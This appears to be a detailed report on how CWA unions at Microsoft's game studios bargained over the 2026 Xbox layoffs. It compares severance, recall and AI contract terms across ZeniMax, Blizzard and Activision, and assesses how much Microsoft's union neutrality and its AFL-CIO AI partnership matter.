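*Xbox Unions In The Dark Despite Negotiating Layoff Protections For Months* (Valentine, 2026) reports that Microsoft had been especially reluctant to grant recall rights to testers. Alison Veneto, a senior editor at Blizzard, found this hard to understand because the company had rehired many people after earlier layoffs, and had therefore paid severance to workers it still needed. Goin guessed that studio managers wanted to control who joined their teams.

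On 6 July 2026 Microsoft announced that it would cut 1,600 jobs in its Xbox division immediately and another 1,600 over the next fiscal year. It also sold four studios, according to Engadget's *Microsoft accused of unfair labor practices*. The immediate cuts included jobs at ZeniMax's studios, among others. CWA wrote in *Union Video Game Workers Fight for Rights Amidst Xbox Layoffs* that hundreds of its members had lost their jobs, and demanded to bargain over severance, outside contracts, transfers and recall rights.

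On 15 July, workers and their supporters rallied outside six studios in the US and Canada. Dozens gathered outside id Software's offices in Richardson, Texas (DeMotte, 2026, *Union workers rally against Xbox layoffs, fight for protections at Richardson protest*).

### CWA's charge against Microsoft

CWA filed an unfair labor practice charge the same day. According to Aftermath's *Unions File Unfair Labor Complaints Against Microsoft*, it argued that Microsoft had to bargain over the layoff decision before acting on it because the unions were in the status quo period. CWA Canada, which represents Bethesda workers in Montreal, took separate legal action there.

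The NLRB docket *Microsoft, Xbox, ZeniMax Media, Inc., id Software, Bethesda Game Studios* (2026) lists four kinds of allegation: changing or repudiating a contract or making unilateral changes, refusing to supply information, bad-faith bargaining, and coercion. The charge names several ZeniMax businesses as employers, including Quality Assurance.

CWA's argument about the status quo period is much stronger for the developers than for the testers. The testers already had a contract, and they had given up bargaining over layoff decisions in Article 2. Some other allegations could still apply to them, particularly the refusal to supply information, which the testers' bargaining committee also complained about.

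Microsoft does not appear to have responded publicly to the charge. It could argue that restructuring its studios was the kind of business decision that *First National Maintenance* leaves to employers. That argument would be weaker at a studio where the same work continued with fewer people. In late July CWA's bargaining committee asked members to report any tasks they inherited from laid-off colleagues, which could help show that the work had continued.

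CWA filed two more charges in August. The first, recorded in NLRB's *Microsoft, Xbox, ZeniMax Media, Inc., and id Software* (2026), again alleges unilateral changes and bad-faith bargaining, and also alleges coercive rules and statements. The other, in NLRB's *Microsoft, Xbox, ZeniMax Media, Inc., and Bethesda Game Studios* (2026), alleges only coercive actions.

There is no sign that the NLRB had ruled on any of the three charges, or that the parties had settled them, by early December 2026. The July charge was open in early August, and the id Software charge was still open on 30 October.

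A quick ruling was unlikely. An NLRB regional office has to investigate a charge before the agency decides whether to prosecute, and a case can then go before a judge, the board in Washington and the federal courts. The board also had a large backlog because it had lacked enough members to decide cases for most of 2025. Aftermath cited an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, that found the NLRB had become 14.2 percent more likely to dismiss unions' charges under President Donald Trump.

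### Bargaining over the 2026 layoffs

The testers and the units without contracts bargained separately with Microsoft over the effects of the layoffs. The only detailed accounts come from the union.

At the testers' session on 22 July, the two sides disagreed on several points, according to CWA District 2-13's *CWA/ZeniMax QA Effects Bargaining Update* (2026):

- **Information.** The company's chief negotiator said the contract did not require ZeniMax to provide what the union had asked for. The union replied that the duty existed apart from the contract. The law supports the union on the general principle, since the duty to bargain includes supplying relevant information.

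- **Access.** Testers had lost access to game tokens, and the union said they should have had 48 hours' notice. Article 27 does require this before the company restricts access to the workplace and its resources, but it can cut off confidential information at once.

- **Volunteers.** The union objected that ZeniMax had not offered a voluntary separation plan first. The contract made this optional, so the union had a weak case.

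- **Bonuses.** The two sides also discussed bonus payments. Under Article 27, testers who worked during the bonus year, which ends on 30 June, can still get a bonus if they are in their 60 days of notice at the start of the month when the company pays it.

ZeniMax sent a proposal that evening that addressed some of the union's concerns.

The units without contracts made less progress. On 29 July they asked the company to return laid-off members to full-time jobs, but it would consider only short-term arrangements, according to CWA District 2-13. The company said it was "disappointed" by the gap between the two sides. On 6 August it answered a new union proposal with what CWA District 2-13 called "significant cuts". By then Microsoft's team consisted of two lawyers and a human resources executive, with nobody from the studios' leadership.

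The two sides planned to meet again on 12 August. CWA District 2-13's bulletin from the end of that month, *District 2-13 Bargaining News* (2026), described the rallies but mentioned no deal, and neither side appears to have announced one since.

### Better terms at Blizzard and Activision

In September 2026, nearly 1,900 Blizzard workers ratified contracts with stronger layoff terms than the ZeniMax testers had. Laid-off Blizzard workers get four weeks' severance plus one week for every six months of service, up to 39 weeks, according to Aftermath's *After Years Of Company Stalling, Blizzard Workers Win Mega-Contract* (2026). At ZeniMax, the four weeks are only a minimum and are not added to the amount for length of service.

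| Time employed | ZeniMax tester, laid off | ZeniMax tester, voluntary plan | Blizzard worker, laid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 5 years | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 10 years | 20 weeks | 40 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 20 years | 39 weeks | 45 weeks | 39 weeks |

Blizzard's recall rights last 14 months from the date of the layoff announcement, according to CWA. That is about as long as at ZeniMax, where testers get 60 days' notice and then a year on the recall list. Blizzard's terms improve on ZeniMax's by letting workers return to any open job they are qualified for in any of the company's union units. For example, an artist laid off from World of Warcraft could move to Diablo. The union originally wanted two years of recall rights, and transfers to other Xbox studios.

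Blizzard workers also have clearer protection against outsourcing than the testers. According to Labor Notes, the company cannot lay off an employee until it has let go any contractor it hired in the past year for similar work, and it cannot replace the employee with a contractor for a year afterwards. The union can check this by comparing dates and job descriptions, whereas the testers' Article 29 would require proof of what caused a layoff.

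The July layoffs may not explain these gains. Paul Cox, a senior World of Warcraft designer, told Aftermath that he didn't think the reaction to the layoffs had influenced the company much. He thought Blizzard mainly wanted to avoid negotiating separately with eight groups. Veneto gave more credit to the workers' regular protests and to the approach of BlizzCon, the company's fan convention. Blizzard had largely escaped the July cuts, so the new terms have not yet been tested in a large layoff.

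The Activision testers' contract, announced on 3 December 2026, also includes recall rights. CWA did not say how long those rights last or what severance the contract provides, so it is not yet clear whether these testers got better terms than those at ZeniMax.

### Can a union stop layoffs?

A week after the July 2026 announcement, LRI Online's *Unions Still Can’t Stop Layoffs, Video Game Workers Are Finding Out* (2026) argued that unions "really have no power against layoffs". LRI advises employers on labor relations, so it has an interest in discouraging workers from joining unions. But some union members had said something similar. Litchfield told Aftermath that the company would do what it wanted in the end.

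The evidence mostly supports LRI on the layoff decision itself. The unions did not stop either round, and Microsoft cut more testers in 2026 than in 2025 despite the extra cost of notice and severance. The clearest exception is the 25 transfer offers at ZeniMax Online Studios. Aftermath noted that CWA members escaped Microsoft's gaming layoffs in early 2024, but few of the company's studios had unions then, so this is weak evidence that membership protected them.

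LRI's claim is wrong if it means that unions make no difference to laid-off workers. Mike Davis, a CWA vice president, said that organized workers have a say when a company makes layoffs, while other workers must accept what management gives them. The ZeniMax Online developers got at least eight weeks' severance and stayed on the payroll about six weeks longer than the testers. The full-time testers benefited less, because the 2025 talks added little to what their contract already guaranteed.

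The pending NLRB charge could show whether a union can also reverse a layoff, though the developers are more likely than the testers to get their jobs back this way.

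## The contract's AI clause and the significance of neutrality at an AI company

The ZeniMax testers' contract lets the company introduce AI tools without the union's consent. Article 15 requires ZeniMax to tell the union when AI may affect testers' work and, if the union asks, to bargain over the effects. Management likewise decides on layoffs and negotiates with the union over their effects.

### What Article 15 requires

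Article 15 of CWA's contract with ZeniMax defines AI as a computer system that makes predictions from past data and learns from its errors. The duty to notify and bargain also covers "any other automation tools", so ZeniMax can't avoid it by arguing that a simple testing script is not AI.

The article requires AI to be "human-centered", meaning that it should add to people's abilities. It also sets out six principles:

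- **Fair:** AI systems should treat all people fairly.
- **Reliable and safe:** They should perform reliably and safely.
- **Private and secure:** They should respect privacy and be secure.
- **Inclusive:** They should empower everyone and engage people.
- **Transparent:** People should be able to understand them.
- **Accountable:** The people who design and deploy them should answer for how they operate.

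CWA's June 2025 summary of the deal lists these principles under the heading "Microsoft's AI policy". Because they are in the contract, the union can file a grievance over them and take it to arbitration. An arbitrator could easily tell whether ZeniMax had given notice of a new tool, but would find it much harder to decide whether the tool was "inclusive".

"Human-centered" also leaves unclear whether AI can replace testers, which is probably the question that matters most to them. A tool that doubles what each tester can do adds to human abilities, but it also lets the company do the same work with half as many testers. The contract sets a goal that technology should "benefit rather than harm workers", but it does not guarantee that no workers will lose their jobs to AI.

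CWA told members in its summary that the labor-management committee would discuss AI in QA work. The final Article 15 does not mention the committee, but Article 6 lets it discuss almost any concern about the testers. It meets every quarter, with up to six members chosen by the union. The committee cannot bargain, but the company must carry out any solution both sides agree on there.

Article 15 sets no deadline for notice and does not require the two sides to bargain before ZeniMax starts using a tool. The union would have to rely on Article 2's general rule of 14 days' notice and bargaining before a change takes effect.

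### The December 2023 agreement

CWA announced the AI terms on 11 December 2023, almost eight months into the contract talks. Speed Matters, a CWA news site, reported the same main terms that appear in the final contract. According to CWA, the December deal was the first union agreement on workplace AI at a major US technology company, and the first in the video game industry.

Dylan Burton, the senior tester at id Software, said the deal had been "a high priority" for the union. Burton said that it was hard to know how AI might affect testers' work, but that the agreement gave them a way to deal with the effects before they happened.

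The terms were tentative until members ratified the whole contract 18 months later. Until then, the union may have had stronger rights over AI than it has now, because the status quo period still limited what ZeniMax could change on its own. The contract added guaranteed notice and arbitration, but Article 2 lets management choose the methods testers use.

The two sides agreed on AI long before they agreed on remote work and outsourcing, probably because the AI terms required little of Microsoft. The company agreed to follow its own principles and to bargain over AI's effects on workers, which US law often requires anyway. The deal also brought good publicity. CWA announced it on the day Microsoft launched an AI partnership with the AFL-CIO, and reported that ZeniMax testers attended the launch.

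### How the clause would apply to a bug-testing tool

Suppose ZeniMax buys an AI tool that plays each new version of a game overnight, looks for crashes and drafts bug reports. Twenty testers used to spend half their time on this work, the equivalent of ten full-time jobs.

ZeniMax would have to notify the union, normally at least 14 days before it started using the tool. The contract doesn't list what the notice must contain, but the union could use its right to relevant information to ask which tasks the tool would take over, how often it made mistakes and whether managers would use its data to judge testers.

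The union could then negotiate over training, workloads and who checks the tool's reports. It could ask ZeniMax to move the 20 testers to other work and promise not to lay them off. ZeniMax would have to discuss these requests but could refuse them, and it could go ahead if the talks reached an impasse.

Other parts of the contract would give the testers firmer rights:

- **Extra pay.** ZeniMax might temporarily assign testers to duties well outside their usual work, such as helping to train the tool. It would have to pay them at least 8 percent more, or $2.40 an hour for someone who earns $30.
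- **New jobs.** If ZeniMax created a new QA job for people who run the tool, the union could insist on agreeing the wages before anyone filled it.
- **Job descriptions.** ZeniMax cannot change existing job titles or descriptions without the union's agreement. This is the closest the union comes to a veto. It could refuse a new description that made checking AI reports part of every tester's job, though ZeniMax might argue that the old description already covered this.

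The union could not stop ZeniMax from buying the tool or cutting ten jobs because of it. Testers who lost their jobs would get 60 days' notice and severance under the contract. The limit on outsourcing in Article 29 probably wouldn't help them, because it covers work the company gives to "internal or external workers", and software is not a worker. The limit might apply if an outside testing firm used the tool to take over the work. The testers also could not strike over the tool before the contract expires in April 2028.

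If ZeniMax gave no notice or refused to bargain, the union could take the case to arbitration. CWA's *It's in Your Contract* reports that members at the news organization POLITICO won an arbitration case after management introduced AI tools without following the safeguards in their contract. The ruling shows that a union can enforce AI terms, but it concerned a different contract and the standards of journalism. There is no public sign that the ZeniMax testers have taken an AI dispute to arbitration.

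### AI terms at Blizzard and Activision

The contracts that Blizzard workers ratified in September 2026 are clearer about timing. They require Blizzard to bargain over AI's effects before it introduces any tool that would "materially impact" union members' work, according to a Kotaku report quoted in Slashdot's *Union Contract with Microsoft Ratified by 1,900 Blizzard Developers and Workers* (2026). AI-assisted work also remains subject to "appropriate human control and review for accuracy and quality".

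| | ZeniMax testers | Blizzard workers |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | AI or other automation "may impact" their work | AI would "materially impact" their work |
| When bargaining takes place | Article 15 does not say; Article 2 requires it before many changes | Before the company introduces the AI |
| Human role | AI must be "human-centered" | Human control and review |
| Committee talks | Allowed, but not mentioned in the AI article | Regular discussion of AI |
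| Length of contract | Until April 2028 | Four to five years |

The Blizzard terms are weaker in one respect, because the word "materially" lets the company argue that a minor tool does not count, while ZeniMax must give notice of any tool that may affect testers' work. The requirement for human review also does not specify how many people Blizzard must employ to do it.

Paul Cox, the senior World of Warcraft designer, told Aftermath that the union would regularly raise AI in its labor-management committee. Alison Veneto, the senior editor, said the union had settled for bargaining over effects partly because nobody could predict what AI would do over the life of the contract. Some Blizzard teams were already under pressure to use more AI. Mahreen Fatima, a senior artist on Diablo, said workers had felt that managers didn't always listen to their concerns about AI, and that the new terms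 gave them "a seat at the table".

Blizzard's testers had won AI terms in a separate contract earlier in 2026. The terms aimed to ensure that workers were "supported, not replaced", according to PC Gamer.

Less is known about the Activision testers' contract, announced on 3 December 2026. CWA says it contains "guardrails on unilateral AI implementations" but has not published the wording. The phrase suggests that Activision must consult or bargain with the union before it introduces AI, but does not show that the union can refuse it.

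### The partnership with the AFL-CIO

In December 2023, Microsoft and the AFL-CIO announced a partnership on AI in a joint release (Microsoft, 2023). The federation's 60 unions, which include CWA, represented 12.5 million workers at the time. The partners aimed to teach union leaders and workers about AI, bring workers' views into its development, and support public policy on skills and training. Microsoft promised workshops through 2026 and "labor summits" where workers would meet its AI developers.

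The partnership also included a neutrality framework for future organizing by any union in the federation. Both sides promised to respect employees' right to join a union, to build cooperative relations and to negotiate contracts. The release does not specify how the parties would count support for a union or who would settle disputes, so the framework appears less definite than Microsoft's 2022 agreement with CWA. CWA's president, Claude Cummings Jr., called the framework "a roadmap for additional workgroups". CWA still signed a separate agreement for the rest of ZeniMax's staff five months later, which suggests the framework was not enough by itself.

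The news site GeekWire described the partnership as part of a public campaign by Microsoft to set itself apart from its rivals on AI. Microsoft held an "AI Labor Summit" in September 2024, but two days later it laid off 650 gaming employees, according to a headline on Slashdot.

The partnership's other results are hard to find. No union outside Microsoft's game studios appears to have formed under the framework, and neither partner appears to have named a product that changed because of workers' feedback.

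The AFL-CIO's technology institute has also worked on a series of proposals for new federal policy. One brief in the series, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers deploy AI. This suggests that the federation does not consider voluntary partnerships sufficient. Some union members are more skeptical still, and *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes pushback from ordinary members against union leaders who embrace the technology.

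### Has a frontier AI company accepted union neutrality?

A frontier AI company builds the most capable general-purpose models. In late 2026, Microsoft's place among these companies depended more on the models of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, than on its own. Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its products and held about 27 percent of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, though later investment may have reduced that share. Microsoft also trains models itself, including MAI-1-preview, which it released in August 2025. OpenAI is a separate employer, and Microsoft's promises to CWA do not bind it.

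Microsoft's detailed neutrality agreements covered only workers at its game companies, who may use AI tools but do not build Microsoft's main models. The AFL-CIO framework and Microsoft's 2022 principles are not limited to games, so the company's AI researchers could try to rely on them, though none appear to have done so. An attempt by them to unionize would test Microsoft's neutrality more, because a strike by the people who train its models could damage its AI business more than a strike by game testers.

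Neutrality helped give the testers a say over AI only indirectly, by making it easier for them to form the union that negotiated Article 15. At Activision, the union's biggest leverage in contract talks was the threat of a strike around the release of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 4, according to Jenna Huffman, a tester on the union's bargaining committee (Carpenter, 2026, *Activision QA Workers On Call of Duty Finalize Union Contract*). Unions elsewhere have won AI terms without any promise from Microsoft. CWA counts 58 contracts with such terms at news organizations alone.

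No other leading AI developer appears to have signed a comparable neutrality agreement by early December 2026. In 2023, Gregory Hoff of the HR Policy Association, an employers' group, wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether other large companies would follow Microsoft. The clearest imitation so far has been inside Microsoft, where the Blizzard and Activision unions won AI terms after the ZeniMax union did.

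Microsoft, a major investor in frontier AI that also sells it and develops its own models, agreed for a limited time not to oppose unions at its game studios.

### How much the precedent matters

The best argument for the precedent is that Microsoft recognized unions representing thousands of workers without the usual opposition, so other technology companies can no longer say that nobody in their position has tried this. Microsoft also continued to recognize new unions after the merger.

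The AI terms matter because ZeniMax cannot change Article 15 on its own before the contract expires, whereas a company can normally rewrite its AI principles whenever it likes. The Blizzard terms will last longer. None of these rights depends on a neutrality agreement, and Blizzard workers won theirs eleven months after the Activision Blizzard agreement expired.

Microsoft had a merger to protect when it first promised neutrality, and other AI developers may never have a similar reason. The workers covered by the agreement still had to bargain for years, and their contracts leave decisions about AI to management. Workers may have to constantly defend even those terms. Fatima told Aftermath that Blizzard workers already knew from other units, including ZeniMax, that the company "will violate the contract".

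Microsoft's example is therefore weak evidence that other AI companies will accept unions. The contract language is more likely to spread, because a union can propose the same terms to an employer that never promised neutrality.

### Influence over how companies build and release AI

None of these contracts gives workers a say over which AI models Microsoft builds, how it tests them for safety or when it releases them. The legal duty to bargain generally does not cover decisions about products. Article 15 commits ZeniMax to apply the six principles across "all of our AI technologies", but the stated purpose is to help employees in their work, so the clause would be a weak basis for challenging the release of a Microsoft model.

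Union members can still protest. Aftermath reported that Microsoft workers, including unionized developers at its Arkane studio, had publicly condemned what they saw as the company's complicity in Israel's treatment of Palestinians. Veneto said that Blizzard's union could take up such a cause only if most of its 1,900 members supported it.

The AFL-CIO partnership was supposed to give workers more direct influence, since the release promised they would help "co-design" technology with Microsoft's developers. The best evidence that a union has shaped Microsoft's AI products is a later deal with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), an AFL-CIO member. In September 2026 the two agreed on protections for students and teachers when schools use AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026). Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, praised the teachers' unions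 but said Congress and the states should have acted first.

The deal also drew criticism from the left. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objected that Microsoft funds the union's AI academy. The site is hostile to the AFT's leaders, but the funding is a fair reason to ask how hard the union would push Microsoft to keep its promises.

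It is unclear whether the AFT deal grew out of the 2023 partnership, although the partners had planned to work with the AFT on technical education. The deal did not depend on Microsoft's neutrality towards its own staff, because the AFT represents teachers who may use Microsoft's products rather than the company's employees.
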